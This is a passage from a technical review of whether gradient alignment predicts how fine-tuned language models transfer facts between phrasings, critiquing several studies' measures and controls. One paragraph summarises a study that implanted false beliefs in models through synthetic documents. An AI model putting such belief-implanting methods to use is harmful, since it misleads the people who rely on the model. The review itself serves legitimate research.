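Projections are most useful when thousands of gradients have to be stored for later. For a few hundred pairs, one can keep the source gradient in memory, compute each target gradient in turn and save only the inner products, one for each weight matrix. Adding these up gives the score for any choice of layers. Hinterleitner, Schoenegger and Roth (2026), in *Select or Project?*, computed their inner products this way in about four hours, while random projections of the same gradients took them more than 900. (They had no room to store the gradients,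 so they had to recompute them. With storage, they estimate at least 300 hours.)

### Which checkpoint

A prediction must use gradients computed at the model's parameters just before training on the source begins. Some evidence suggests that these initial gradients are informative about a whole run. In Zhang and colleagues' experiments, training on data chosen using the base model before fine-tuning achieved 84% of its largest reduction in task loss within the first 10 of 80 steps. But those experiments adapted models to broad skills such as arithmetic and coding, and learning an invented fact may take longer.

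The pretrained model may also be the wrong starting point, because training on other facts can change how well a new fact transfers. This happened in Allen-Zhu and Li's experiments. One solution is to train first on other facts in the same formats, then compute the gradients before any of the test facts appear. Krasheninnikov and colleagues did this with invented definitions. The score is still a forecast as long as training on the test facts starts from the same checkpoint.

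### Inner product, cosine and squared distance

Three measures of alignment are in use, and a simple identity links them:

$$\|g_{\text{tgt}} - g_{\text{src}}\|^2 = \|g_{\text{tgt}}\|^2 + \|g_{\text{src}}\|^2 - 2\,\|g_{\text{tgt}}\|\,\|g_{\text{src}}\| \cos(g_{\text{tgt}}, g_{\text{src}})$$

The term after the minus sign is twice the inner product. A small squared distance is supposed to indicate alignment, but it also depends on the gradients' lengths. Here are two invented pairs:

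| | Gradient lengths | Cosine | Inner product | Squared distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pair A | 1 and 1 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 1.6 |
| Pair B | 3 and 3 | 0.5 | 4.5 | 9.0 |

Pair B is better aligned by cosine and by inner product, yet its gradients are much further apart. Krasheninnikov and colleagues found a similar disagreement, which they attribute to differences in gradient length. If we first scale both gradients to length 1, the squared distance becomes $2 - 2\cos$ and adds no information beyond the cosine. We therefore see little reason to use distance to predict transfer.

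The choice between the other two is harder. The inner product estimates the change in the target's loss. Zhang and colleagues give cosine similarity a related meaning, by dividing the improvement by the length of the step that produced it:

$$\frac{L_{\text{tgt}}(\theta) - L_{\text{tgt}}(\theta - \eta\, g_{\text{src}})}{\eta\, \|g_{\text{src}}\|} \approx \|g_{\text{tgt}}\| \cos(g_{\text{tgt}}, g_{\text{src}})$$

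For a fixed target, cosine similarity ranks sources by how much they help per unit of distance the parameters move. The ranking does not hold across targets, because $\|g_{\text{tgt}}\|$ varies between them. Hinterleitner and colleagues prefer cosine similarity because a few very long gradients could otherwise dominate the comparison.

Cosine similarity also makes some differences between studies harmless. Qin, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Why Does New Knowledge Create Messy Ripple Effects in LLMs?*, differentiate the probability $P$ of the answer instead of its negative logarithm. By the chain rule, $\nabla(-\log P) = -\nabla P / P$, so for two phrasings

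$$\nabla L_{\text{tgt}} \cdot \nabla L_{\text{src}} = \frac{\nabla P_{\text{tgt}} \cdot \nabla P_{\text{src}}}{P_{\text{tgt}}\, P_{\text{src}}}$$

The two minus signs cancel. The factors $1/P$ change the gradients' lengths but not their directions, and cosine similarity divides by the lengths, so it is the same for loss gradients and probability gradients. The inner product does depend on which gradients we use. If the two answers have probabilities of 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100, the inner product of the loss gradients is 100,000 times that of the probability gradients. This factor varies from pair to pair, so the two inner products can rank the same pairs differently.

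This equality holds only for individual examples. If one averages the gradients of several examples before taking the cosine, each gradient has its own factor $1/P$, so the two averages can point in different directions.

### Why retrieving a paraphrase is not predicting transfer

*Select or Project?* appears to provide strong evidence that gradients can be used to recognise a reworded text. Hinterleitner and colleagues took 988 prompt-response pairs from the fine-tuning data of a 1.2-billion-parameter version of OLMo and made two new versions of each. In one, GPT-4o-mini paraphrased both the prompt and the response. In the other, the fine-tuned OLMo model wrote a new response to the paraphrased prompt.

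They compared each new version's gradient with those of the original and the four other training examples that shared the most words with it. They counted a success if the original had the highest cosine similarity of the five, so guessing would succeed 20% of the time.

| Gradient used | Paraphrased | Model-generated |
|---|---|---|
| Full gradient | 0.993 | 0.218 |
| Feed-forward layers (average over the three types of matrix) | 0.992 | 0.246 |
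| Attention, query matrices | 0.976 | 0.255 |
| Attention, key matrices | 0.916 | 0.208 |
| Attention, value matrices | 0.980 | 0.198 |
| Input embeddings | 0.993 | 0.231 |
| Best subset found by search | 0.998 | about 0.36 |

Most of the figures for parts of the model are averages over individual matrices in different layers. In the few failures with paraphrased text, GPT-4o-mini had often followed an instruction instead of rewording it. For example, when a prompt asked for a sentence to be translated, it translated the sentence.

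With 988 examples, an accuracy of 0.218 is barely distinguishable from guessing. Gradients from some parts of the network predicted better than the full gradient. To find the best subset, the researchers added one weight matrix at a time, always choosing the one that raised accuracy most. They appear to have chosen the matrices and measured accuracy on the same examples, so the subset's accuracy of 0.36 is probably somewhat too high. Random projections reproduced the full gradient's similarities almost perfectly, so they couldn't improve on its accuracy.

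These results don't measure transfer, because no model was trained on the originals to see whether its loss on the paraphrases fell. Hinterleitner and colleagues call retrieval a "necessary condition" for reliable influence estimates, but it may not even be necessary for predicting transfer. To be retrieved, the original only needs a higher cosine similarity to the paraphrase than four other texts have, so 0.02 would be enough if theirs were 0.01. By the same test, the statement that Orla Venn designed the Kestrel Bridge might easily be the closest match for its reversal, since both contain the same names, even though a model fine-tuned on one order typically can't produce the other.

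Failure at retrieval does not rule out transfer either. When the model writes its own response, it may say something so different from the original that the two share no fact to recognise. Training on the original could still make that response more likely.

There are two further differences. The gradients came from the final model, which had already trained on the originals, so they could not serve as a forecast. The responses are also typically several hundred tokens long, so a paraphrase keeps many of the original's names and technical terms. The input embeddings alone reached 0.993, which suggests that shared words could explain much of the success.

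### Measuring transfer

To measure transfer, one has to train on the source and see what happens to the target. Qin and colleagues, who study edits to a model's knowledge, define three outcome measures that also suit ordinary training. The log-likelihood gain compares the target answer $a_{\text{tgt}}$, given its question or opening words $q_{\text{tgt}}$, before and after training:

$$G_{\text{tgt}} = \log P_{\theta'}(a_{\text{tgt}} \mid q_{\text{tgt}}) - \log P_{\theta}(a_{\text{tgt}} \mid q_{\text{tgt}})$$

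The target's gain, $G_{\text{tgt}}$, is the fall in the answer's loss, so the inner product of the source and target gradients is its natural predictor. The relative gain, $G_{\text{tgt}} / G_{\text{src}}$, divides the target's gain by the source's. To first order, it equals the inner product divided by the squared length of the source gradient, provided that $G_{\text{src}}$ is measured with the training loss. The relative gain corrects for facts that are harder to learn, but it becomes erratic when the source has hardly improved.

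Exact match checks whether the model produces the right answer. A single attempt gives only a yes or a no, so Qin and colleagues sample 50 short answers to each query and score each pair by the proportion that contain the correct answer.

These measures can disagree. Suppose the target answer's probability rises from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100, while the source answer's rises from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 2. The target's log-likelihood gain is 4.6 and its relative gain is 0.74, but fifty samples would probably not include the correct answer even once. Since gradients predict changes in loss, a fair test reports the gain in log-likelihood, along with exact match to show whether the gain made any practical difference.

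The gain can also be misleading, because training on "Kestrel Bridge" might make every bridge name more likely. Subtracting the gain of a wrong answer of the same type, such as "Heron Bridge", isolates what the model learned about this fact. The predictor should then use the gradient of the difference between the two answers' losses as its target gradient.

Matelsky, Ungar and Kording (2024), in *Empirical influence functions to understand the logic of fine-tuning*, measured transfer pair by pair. They wrote short statements about invented entities and trained a fresh copy of Phi-3, a model with 3.8 billion parameters, on each statement alone. Then they recorded how the loss on every other statement changed, dividing by the number of tokens so that long sentences would not count more. The changes depended strongly on shared words and only weakly on meaning. For example, training on "A is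 bigger than B" and "B is bigger than C" made "A is bigger than C" no more likely than "C is bigger than A".

Their results also show a statistical trap. Some sentences affected all the others when the model trained on them, and some became more likely whatever the model trained on. Gradient length could produce both patterns, so a score might correlate well with transfer across all pairs without containing any information about which phrasing goes with which. To remove them, let $G_{ij}$ be the gain on target $j$ after training on source $i$, and compute

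$$G_{ij} - \bar{G}_{i\cdot} - \bar{G}_{\cdot j} + \bar{G}$$

where the bars denote the average for that source, the average for that target and the average over all pairs. The same correction applies to the alignment scores. Zhang and colleagues found a similar need for it in gradients. Two random batches of 128 training examples had a median cosine similarity of 0.81, simply because all the batches shared a common direction, so they subtracted the average gradient before comparing.

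### Comparison pairs

A high score for a paraphrase means little until we know the score for texts that resemble the source in other ways. For the source "Orla Venn is the designer of the Kestrel Bridge", a fair test needs at least these targets:

| Target | Example | What it checks |
|---|---|---|
| Same fact, reworded | Orla Venn drew up the design of the Kestrel Bridge. | Transfer itself |
| Different fact, same template | Tomas Reck is the designer of the Heron Bridge. | Effect of the sentence pattern |
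| Different fact, same answer | Tomas Reck lives beside the Kestrel Bridge. | Effect of producing the same tokens |
| Unrelated text | Frogs and toads often hibernate in winter. | Effect of training on anything at all |

(The frogs come from Matelsky and colleagues, who found that training on invented facts made this sentence slightly different in likelihood too.)

The template matters because gradients depend strongly on format. Kim and colleagues rewrote questions from five benchmarks in seven answer formats, such as true/false, multiple choice and JSON, and computed gradients for 64 examples of each benchmark-format combination in eight models. Gradients from different benchmarks in the same type of format had a cosine similarity of about 0.4, after a correction for noise in the individual gradients, while those from the same benchmark in different types of format had a similarity of about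 0.

Kim and colleagues averaged over all pairings of the 64 examples in one format with the 64 in another. At most one pairing in 64 involves the same question, so averaging would heavily dilute any alignment specific to a fact. Their result therefore doesn't rule out alignment between two phrasings of one fact in different formats. But it does show that a test of transfer from statements to questions needs comparison questions about other facts in the same format. The test should compare the Venn statement's alignment with the Venn question to its alignment with the question about Tomas Reck.

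The test needs the same-answer control because two residuals have a large inner product whenever their correct tokens match. If the statement about where Tomas Reck lives aligns with the source as strongly as the paraphrase does, the score reflects the words "Kestrel Bridge" rather than the fact of who designed the bridge.

### What counts as a prediction

A score predicts transfer only if the experimenter computes it before training on the fact and it is accurate for individual pairs, not just for groups of pairs.

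Nayak, Rodriguez-Diaz and colleagues (2026), in *A Critical Look at Targeted Instruction Selection*, provide a good example of success with groups. They sorted a large pool of training examples into ten groups by gradient similarity to a target task, trained Llama-2-7B on 500 examples from each group, and measured the loss on the task. The closer the group, the lower the loss tended to be. Sorting by hidden states or by sentence embeddings gave weak or inconsistent trends. (The link between gradients and actual task performance was less reliable. On four of the five tasks, the closest group by embeddings performed better than the closest group by gradients, despite its higher loss.)

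Zhang and colleagues repeated the test on 20 combinations of model and task. The average rank correlation between group and loss was 0.89 for the gradient method of Xia and colleagues and 0.71 for output-layer gradients, even though output-layer gradients had agreed only moderately with full gradients on individual examples. Averaging over 500 examples hides many errors, so results like these can't show whether a model will transfer the Venn statement to a particular question.

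The score should also improve on predictions made from word overlap alone. Sometimes overlap predicts nearly all of the outcome. *User as Engram* (2026) describes a language model that stores new facts in memory slots keyed to short sequences of words. After the researchers wrote a fact under one phrasing, the model gave the right answer to half of 20 other phrasings. It succeeded when they ended in the same tokens as the original and failed when the wording diverged. This follows from the design of the memory, and ordinary fine-tuning may be more flexible. But a gradient score that only detected shared endings would predict these results well.

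Gradients contain information that simple text similarity lacks. *GradientSpace* (2025) found that, across 500 sentence pairs, the similarity of two sentences' embeddings poorly predicted the similarity of their gradients in Llama-2-7B. This result does not show whether the additional information is related to transfer or is noise.

To test whether gradient alignment adds predictive information, the experimenter can fit two predictors of each pair's gain. The first uses only word overlap, answer length and the kind of rewording, and the second also uses gradient alignment. If the second is more accurate on facts not used for fitting, alignment adds information that the other features lack. All phrasings of a fact must be in the same set, either fitting or test, because otherwise the predictors could learn which facts are easy. The experimenter should also choose the layers, metric and checkpoint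 using only the fitting set, since trying many combinations on the test set would eventually produce a good score by chance.

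## Alignment measured before the facts are learned

An alignment score is a forecast only if it is measured before the model trains on the facts. Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues took such a measurement in *Meta- (out-of-context) learning in neural networks* (2023; expanded version 2024). They first taught a model that statements with one tag are true and statements with another are false. Before training it on new statements with the same tags, they measured how well the gradients of those statements aligned with the gradients of questions about them. Alignment was higher for the tag whose statements later transferred better. But this compares two groups of statements, not individual facts.

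### Teaching a model which tag to trust

The researchers gave each of 4,000 famous people an alias, a random string of characters. A definition consists of a tag, an alias and a name. For example, "qwerty xyz Cleopatra" means that xyz is Cleopatra. The tag is also a random string, so the model can't rely on what it learned in pre-training about words like "define". Each person has six questions, about gender, birth, death, region, occupation and nationality. For example, the answer to "When was xyz born?" is "1st century BC". Most dates give only the decade or century, because an exact birth date could identify a person almost as well as a definition. Definitions and questions are always separate training examples.

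| Stage | People | Definition | Tag | Training questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1,000 | True | Reliable | 5 each |
| First | 1,000 | False | Unreliable | 5 each |
| First | 400 | None | None | 5 each |
| First | 400, under their own names | None | None | 5 each |
| Second | 400 | True | Reliable | None |
| Second | 400 | True | Unreliable | None |
| Neither | 400 | None | None | None |

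A false definition names a different person from the one the alias stands for in the questions.

Krasheninnikov and colleagues fine-tuned Pythia-2.8B, an open language model, for 20 passes through the first-stage data and then 10 passes through the second-stage definitions. They assigned people to groups at random, and all the second-stage definitions were true, so the two second-stage groups differed systematically only in their tags.

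Then they asked the model all six questions about each new alias. Over 20 runs, each with fresh aliases, tags and groups, average accuracy was higher for aliases whose definitions had the reliable tag. The gap was wider for direct questions such as "What is the name of xyz?". Training loss was almost the same for both kinds of definition, so the model had learned them equally well and differed only in how well it used them to answer questions.

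The second-stage training data contained no questions, so nothing in that stage rewarded this difference. The model must have acquired it in the first stage, when using the reliable-tag definitions lowered the loss on questions. The tags had no effect on what the model absorbed when the first-stage tags were unrelated to truth, and the gap grew as they became more informative. When 95% of the reliable-tag definitions were true and 95% of the others were false, the model relied more on false definitions with the reliable tag than on true ones with the unreliable tag.

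The effect also appeared in Llama-2-7B, with questions about books and films, and in a small transformer trained from scratch on number puzzles. In the puzzles, true definitions stopped making a difference in either stage when each alias had more than the usual 12 training questions. A model that can work out what an alias means from the questions alone probably gains little by using the definition.

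### The gradient measurements

During the first stage, Krasheninnikov and colleagues also computed gradients for the definitions and questions of the second-stage aliases, which the model had not yet seen. For each tag, they averaged the alignment between every definition and its own questions:

$$A = \frac{1}{nk}\sum_{i,\,j}\rho\left(g_{\text{def},\,i},\; g_{\text{question},\,ij}\right)$$

Here $n$ is the number of definitions with that tag, $k$ is the number of questions per definition, and $\rho$ is the inner product, the cosine similarity or the squared distance. The gradients are with respect to all the model's parameters.

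Measured over 10 runs at the end of the first stage, the inner product and cosine similarity were both higher for the reliable tag. The squared distance was similar or larger for the reliable tag, so by this measure its alignment was no better.

The researchers attribute this to gradient length, since definitions with the reliable tag had longer gradients. This explanation is plausible, but the disagreement is still a problem for their causal account because, according to the theory they rely on, squared distance is the measure closest to what stochastic gradient descent reduces. Length also affects the inner product but not the cosine, so the cosine result is the most informative of the three.

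The questions' gradients also appeared longer in the reliable-tag group, which is odd because the questions contain no tag. The groups were random, and the model had seen neither group's aliases before the second stage. If the researchers measured these lengths at the same checkpoint, the two groups' gradients should have had the same average length. The difference may be chance, but it suggests that part of the gap in inner products was unrelated to the tags.

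Krasheninnikov and colleagues made the same measurements for the first-stage aliases, over five runs. All three measures, including squared distance, showed better alignment for the reliable tag. This is unsurprising, because the model had already trained on those definitions and questions, and the false definitions contradicted their questions. These measurements show alignment accompanying transfer, whereas the second-stage measurements were taken before transfer.

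### Why one comparison is not enough

The forecast was partly bound to succeed, because the inner product determines the effect of a small enough gradient step. The advantage's persistence is more informative. The researchers trained with Adafactor, an optimiser that rescales gradients much as Adam does, and after 10 passes the model's answers were still more accurate for the reliable-tag aliases.

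However, a random guess would have ranked the two groups correctly half the time. The 10 runs show that the ranking is reproducible, but they all repeat the same comparison. The groups also differ in tag, and someone who knew how the tags had worked in the first stage could have made the same forecast without computing any gradients.

The same data allowed a stronger test. Each run had 400 new definitions per tag, with six questions about each, so the researchers could have checked whether definitions with higher alignment led to better answers within a tag. They do not report this comparison, so the experiment supports group-level prediction but does not test pair-level prediction.

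They also did not compare definitions with questions about other aliases. They wanted to measure every pair, but a GPU's memory can hold only a few gradients from models with over a billion parameters. Without mismatched pairs, we can't tell whether the definition of xyz aligns with questions about xyz in particular, because definitions with the reliable tag might align better with every question in this format.

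Some of the alignment may come from spelling. An alias is usually several tokens long, and the gradients include every token of both texts. A gradient step on the definition therefore helps the model complete the alias in the question, whoever the alias stands for. This should affect both tags about equally, so it probably doesn't explain the gap between them, but it could obscure differences between individual facts.

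Another limitation is that the six questions are not strictly rewordings of the definition. A model can use "xyz is Cleopatra" to answer when xyz was born only if it has learned when Cleopatra was born. "What is the name of xyz?" is much closer to a rewording, and the tag made a larger difference to accuracy on such questions. But the alignment scores are for the questions about birth, occupation and so on.

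### Selective retrieval

Krasheninnikov and colleagues also consider a second explanation, which they call selective retrieval. In the first stage, the model stores definitions in its parameters slightly differently for each tag. It also learns to retrieve the reliable-tag definitions when answering questions and to avoid the others. In the second stage, it stores the new definitions in the same two ways, so it again retrieves those with the reliable tag more readily.

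The gradient measurements can't distinguish selective retrieval from gradient alignment. If the model uses reliable-tag definitions more when it answers questions, a training step on such a definition changes its answers more, so the inner product is higher. The researchers note that the two hypotheses are compatible. Gradient alignment would explain why training produces the effect, and selective retrieval would describe how the trained parameters implement it.

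Probing provides some separate evidence. If the model suppresses unreliable-tag definitions while answering, its internal state should contain some trace of which tag an alias had. A probe, a simple classifier that takes this state as input, might recover the tag. In a 2024 summary of their work, Krasheninnikov and colleagues report that the probe failed for definitions in the usual order of tag, alias and person, even though the tag still affected the answers. They call selective retrieval "wrong / incomplete as stated" and say they are still unsure what causes the effect.

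A failed probe is fairly weak evidence, since the model could hold the information in a form that a simple classifier can't read. But probes can detect when a model learned about an alias, which makes it somewhat more surprising that the probe could not find the tag. In a follow-up, *Fresh in memory*, Krasheninnikov, Turner and Krueger (2025) fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B on six groups of aliased people, one after another. Probes could tell aliases in the first group from those in the last with over 90% accuracy, including aliases not used to train the probes. After another 30 passes through all the data mixed together, accuracy was still about 63%, where guessing would give 50%. The follow-up did not measure gradient alignment.

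The order of words in the definitions also suggests that the tag acts during learning. A tag placed after the person's name can't affect the loss or the gradient on that name, since the model predicts the name before it reads the tag. Krasheninnikov and colleagues tried all six orders. With the order alias, person, tag, the tag had no significant effect on questions that asked for the person's name. It did have a weaker but clear effect on the six ordinary questions, perhaps through the gradients of the tag's own tokens. If the tag only mattered at retrieval, the model could in principle store it with the alias in either position. (When the person came before the alias, the effect mostly disappeared for both kinds of question, as the reversal curse would lead one to expect.)

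A simpler interpretation is that the model has learned that one tag means "is" and the other means "isn't". Krasheninnikov and colleagues consider this a reasonable description, but it doesn't explain why a training step on the definitions should change later answers more for one tag than for the other. The second-stage loss measures only how well the model predicts the text of the definitions.

### Later evidence on source reliability

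Other researchers have found that models learn to favour more reliable sources, although none of the following studies measured gradient alignment.

*Taken out of context* (2023) fine-tuned GPT-3 on descriptions of 60 invented chatbots from two invented news sources, which contradicted each other. For 40 of the chatbots, the data also included a description without a source, which agreed with one of the two. For the other 20, the model gave the more reliable source's description 98% of the time when that source had always been right, and 92% when it had been right three times out of four. When the sources were equally reliable, it gave the first source's description 60% of the time.

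Li, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Formality is Favored*, fine-tuned LLaMA-2-7B on contradictory biographies of 1,000 invented people. When one version was in the style of a newspaper and the other in the style of a novel, the model gave the newspaper-style version a higher probability in 63.9% of comparisons. The figure was 64.8% when the test sentences were also in the style of a novel. A predictor based on similarity of style would have chosen the novel-style version there, so this case could test whether a gradient score predicts the model's preference better than similarity of style does.

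Li and colleagues could also change these preferences by adding neutral biographies. When these supported both styles equally, the preference for newspapers disappeared, and when nine out of ten supported the novels, it reversed. This fits the finding of Krasheninnikov and colleagues that a model absorbs more from a text if similar texts have helped it predict other training data.

The effect may be much weaker in realistic documents. *Believe It or Not* (2025) implanted false beliefs in language models by fine-tuning them on synthetic documents. The AI model Claude revised the documents so that the people and institutions in them were well known and credible, fictional but believable, or absent. These changes had little effect on how well the models learned the claims. However, the experiment did not include contradictory documents from a competing source, and no earlier training stage had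 taught the models which sources to trust. If gradient alignment tracks transfer, it should be about the same for all these versions of a document. Testing this would be a useful check on a score that was higher for the reliable tag.

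## Gradient alignment when statements and questions are trained together or in turn

Zhang, Heinzerling and colleagues tracked gradient alignment to explain why training on statements and questions together works better than training on them in turn. They found that alignment was high in mixed training and lower when the questions came afterwards, and they conclude that aligned gradients make the facts retrievable. The evidence for this conclusion is weaker than it looks, mainly because their alignment score depends directly on whether the model answers correctly.

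### Ten thousand invented people

The researchers wrote a six-sentence biography for each of 10,000 invented people, giving the person's birth date, birth city, university, job, employer and blood type in that order. They drew the wording of each sentence from 21 to 33 templates, but each person had only one biography. Each attribute also had one fixed question, such as "What is the job of Meghan Charles?"

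In two-stage training, the model trained on all the biographies and then on questions about 5,000 of the people. In mixed training, it trained on the same biographies and questions shuffled together. The test questions were about the other 5,000 people. This is Allen-Zhu and Li's original contrast applied to pre-trained models: Llama-3.2 3B, Pythia 2.8B and Qwen-3 4B. In a short paper of March 2026, Zhang and colleagues break down the advantage of mixed training, more than 38 percentage points on average, by attribute for two of the models:

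| Attribute | Llama, two-stage | Llama, mixed | Pythia, two-stage | Pythia, mixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birth date | 78.9% | 89.0% | 9.2% | 57.3% |
| Birth city | 47.8% | 89.4% | 17.2% | 61.4% |
| University | 21.7% | 79.4% | 7.5% | 58.3% |
| Job | 19.1% | 74.5% | 6.6% | 57.0% |
| Employer | 16.4% | 64.8% | 3.1% | 35.2% |
| Blood type | 31.3% | 51.3% | 19.7% | 24.2% |
| Average | 35.9% | 74.7% | 10.5% | 48.9% |

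Forgetting doesn't explain the gap, because Llama completed 97.2% of the attributes correctly after two-stage training and 97.4% after mixed training when given the beginning of a biography. The amount of training was also similar. Judging by the batch sizes and number of updates, Llama processed roughly 320,000 examples in two-stage training and 340,000 in mixed training.

After two-stage training, Llama's accuracy fell steeply with distance from the person's name. It rose again for blood type, but a random guess among the eight blood types is right one time in eight.

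### The gradient at a hidden state

The score in this study doesn't use gradients with respect to the model's parameters. Just before Llama has to produce a person's job, whether in a biography or in answer to a question, its 26th layer (of 28) contains a hidden state $h$, a vector from which the rest of the network produces the answer. Zhang and colleagues differentiate the loss with respect to this vector. The resulting gradient $g$ shows which change to the hidden state would make the correct job more likely. Their measure of gradient consistency is a cosine similarity:

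$$\text{Cons}_{\text{grad}} = \cos\left(U^\top g_{\text{question}},\; U^\top g_{\text{biography}}\right)$$

Here $U$ projects both gradients onto a smaller set of directions that the researchers consider relevant to recall.

For facts that the model recalled correctly under mixed training, consistency stayed between about 0.8 and 1.0 throughout. In two-stage training, the gradients diverged sharply while the model trained on biographies. Consistency jumped when the questions began, but remained below 0.7. These figures are for the job attribute, which the researchers chose because it showed a clear gap in recall and in hidden states. They report similar behaviour in Pythia and Qwen.

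A high score at the hidden state doesn't guarantee that the parameter gradients align. For a weight matrix that takes $h$ as its input, the inner product for two phrasings factors as it does for the output layer, with $\delta$, the loss gradient at the matrix's output, in place of the residual:

$$(\delta_{\text{tgt}} \cdot \delta_{\text{src}})\,(h_{\text{tgt}} \cdot h_{\text{src}})$$

Gradient consistency is closely related to the first factor but leaves out the second. If the two hidden states are perpendicular, a gradient step on the biography doesn't change what this matrix outputs for the question, even if both phrasings require the same output.

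Zhang and colleagues measured hidden-state similarity separately, using the same projection. For jobs, 76% of the held-out people were above the study's threshold for consistent states after mixed training, compared with 20% after two-stage training.

### How much of the separation is built in

Zhang and colleagues approximate the layers after $h$ as a single matrix that turns $h$ into a score for every token. Under that approximation, the gradient at $h$ depends only on $h$ and the correct answer. If a biography and a question have the same correct answer and produce the same hidden state, their gradients are identical. So similar hidden states would produce aligned gradients even if the gradients had not made the states similar.

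The score may also separate right answers from wrong ones for a fairly trivial reason. If the tokens' readout directions are all perpendicular and equally long, the cosine similarity of the hidden-state gradients equals that of the residuals. Suppose the model gives the correct job 99% probability when completing the biography and spreads the rest evenly over a large vocabulary. If it gives the correct job 90% probability when answering the question and spreads the rest in the same way, the cosine is 1. If it gives almost all its probability to one wrong job, the cosine is $1/\sqrt{2}$, or about 0.71.

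This calculation involves no shared parameters and no transfer. (Real readout directions aren't perpendicular, and the projection changes the angles, so the resemblance to the measured values is probably a coincidence.)

The same reasoning could explain the changes during training. Before the model knows anyone's job, it may make much the same guess in both formats, so the gradients align. Training on biographies then improves its predictions in only one format. Once question training teaches the model to respond with a job, even a wrong one, the gradients become more similar again.

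The choice of $U$ adds another problem. Zhang and colleagues fitted it to preserve the information needed to predict answers, but also to satisfy a condition on the difference between a fact's biography state and its question state. This difference was to vary as much as possible for facts the model failed to recall, and as little as possible for facts it recalled. They then used $U$ to show that recalled facts have consistent states and the others don't. (In the appendix, the sign of this penalty contradicts the description, which may be a misprint.)

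This is more worrying because they almost certainly fitted $U$ on some of the same people they scored. The scores are for the 5,000 held-out people, and the paper describes the fitting data only as the states of "all individuals". After two-stage training, Llama correctly answered every question about the other 5,000 people, so there were no failures among them to fit.

The fractions of people above the threshold, 76% and 20%, are also suspiciously close to Llama's accuracy on jobs, 74.5% and 19.1%. Consistency may determine recall, but a measure fitted to recall would give the same match. The gradient result is less vulnerable to this problem because the researchers fitted $U$ to hidden states, not gradients. It would still be more convincing if they had fitted $U$ on half of the held-out people, scored the other half and also reported the cosine without any projection.

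### Shared parameters

Zhang and colleagues also looked for parameters that receive substantial updates from both biographies and questions. These made up about 9.3% of the parameters relevant to recall but contributed over 59% of the model's performance. On Llama, they accounted for 58.2% accuracy after mixed training and 27.6% after two-stage training.

Those two figures differ mostly because the models' overall accuracy differs. Dividing them by the average accuracies of 74.7% and 35.9% gives 78% and 77%, so the shared parameters contribute about the same proportion in both models. There were about a quarter more shared parameters after mixed training (0.47 million against 0.38 million), but a difference of this size is hard to interpret because the researchers identified these parameters using only 20 people.

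The first version of the study, from 2025, reports a test of such parameters in Pythia. Transplanting less than 0.1% of the fine-tuned weights from the mixed run into the original pre-trained model gave 48.0% accuracy on the held-out questions. When the shared parameters were first reset to their pre-trained values, accuracy was 9.9%. The corresponding figures for two-stage training were 9.9% and 4.0%. Resetting the same number of randomly chosen parameters in the fully fine-tuned models made almost no difference.

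This is good evidence that the model uses the shared parameters to answer questions. It doesn't show that aligned gradients stored the facts in them, because two examples can both update a parameter strongly but in opposite directions.

### From gradients to recall

Zhang and colleagues describe a causal chain. The joint loss aligns the gradients of the two formats, the aligned gradients pull a fact's hidden states towards a common point, and the shared state lets a question retrieve what the model learned from the biography. Their experiments support the steps unevenly:

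| Proposed effect | Evidence | Tested by intervention? |
|---|---|---|
| Mixed training improves recall | Accuracy after each kind of training | Yes |
| Mixed training aligns the gradients | Consistency during each kind of training | Yes, but with a questionable score |
| Aligned gradients make hidden states similar | Both measures follow similar curves | No |
| Similar hidden states enable recall | A fixed classifier applied to both states | No |
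| Shared parameters support recall | Accuracy after resetting them | Yes |

The first step is puzzling because the joint loss never included questions about the 5,000 test people. The gradient alignment for those people must have generalised from questions about others, so the joint loss can't fully explain it.

The researchers call the classifier result causal evidence. They trained a linear classifier to read answers from the hidden states of questions, then applied it to the hidden states of biographies, where it found far more correct answers after two-stage training. Since the classifier was fixed, the difference must lie in the states. But the model computes its answer from the hidden state, so a failure had to show up there in some form. An intervention would test causation by putting the biography's state into the model while it answers the question and checking whether the answer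 changes.

In *Learning a Fact Is Not Learning How to Retrieve It*, Jang, Kim and Lee (2026) fine-tuned small language models on sentences about invented countries, such as "The capital of X is Y". Pythia-410M then gave the correct capital 99.7% of the time after "The capital of X is", but never after "- Capital of X:". When the researchers replaced the hidden state just before the answer in the second prompt with the one from the first, accuracy rose from 0% to 96.3%. The opposite swap reduced accuracy on the original wording to 2.3%.

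While the model trained on the usual sentences, they also shifted its hidden state towards the state for a different wording, which they had computed from other facts. After training, they removed the shift and tested the model on a third wording, "The capital of X:". Accuracy was 94.3%, compared with 2.4% without the shift and 10.0% with a random shift.

These results strongly support the link from hidden states to recall, at least for short sentences about a single fact. They may also fit a gradient account, because moving the source's hidden state towards the target's increases the second factor in the formula for a weight matrix, which should raise the alignment of the parameter gradients. But Jang and colleagues didn't report gradients, so the link from aligned gradients to similar hidden states remains untested. Testing it would require changing the alignment without directly changing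 the hidden states.

Zhang and colleagues computed alignment from checkpoints saved during training and compared it with recall in the same runs, so they did not use it as a forecast. Their two-stage runs would have allowed one, because at the end of the first stage the model has seen every biography but no questions. One could measure the alignment of each held-out fact at that point, complete the question training, and check whether the model is more likely to recall the better-aligned facts.

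### Is training in turn really the problem?

In their short paper of March 2026, Zhang and colleagues conclude that the inconsistency comes mainly from the length of the text or the attribute's late position, rather than from the difference between a statement and a question. When they replaced the full biography with a single sentence about the person's job, the gap between what a classifier could read from the statement and from the question shrank to less than 10 points, even after two-stage training.

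A small difference could also mean that the model fails on both, and the longer study gives evidence for this. The researchers trained a classifier to predict the job from the model's final hidden state, giving the model either the full biography up to the job or only the name and the words introducing the job. With the short input, the classifier reached 81.6% of its full-input accuracy after mixed training, but only 47.8% after two-stage training. Much as Allen-Zhu and Li found, the two-stage model had apparently learned to rely on the earlier attributes in the biography, which a question doesn't include.

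Training on statements and then on questions can also work very well, as it did for Allen-Zhu and Li when the training data included five varied biographies of each person. Wu, Das and colleagues also report that their two-phase "memorize-then-generalize" method lets language models generalise from facts they first memorised by rote.

Jang and colleagues reversed the usual order, training a model on capitals in five formats before teaching it new capitals only as statements. The model then correctly answered 97.7% of prompts of the form "- Capital of X:", which had appeared in neither stage. A model that saw only statements in the first stage answered none correctly. Accuracy was still 63.9% when the first stage used one other format and paired every country with the wrong capital, so the model had learned something about responding to formats that didn't depend on the facts. But after training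 on the five formats, accuracy on "X's capital is" was only 16.5%.

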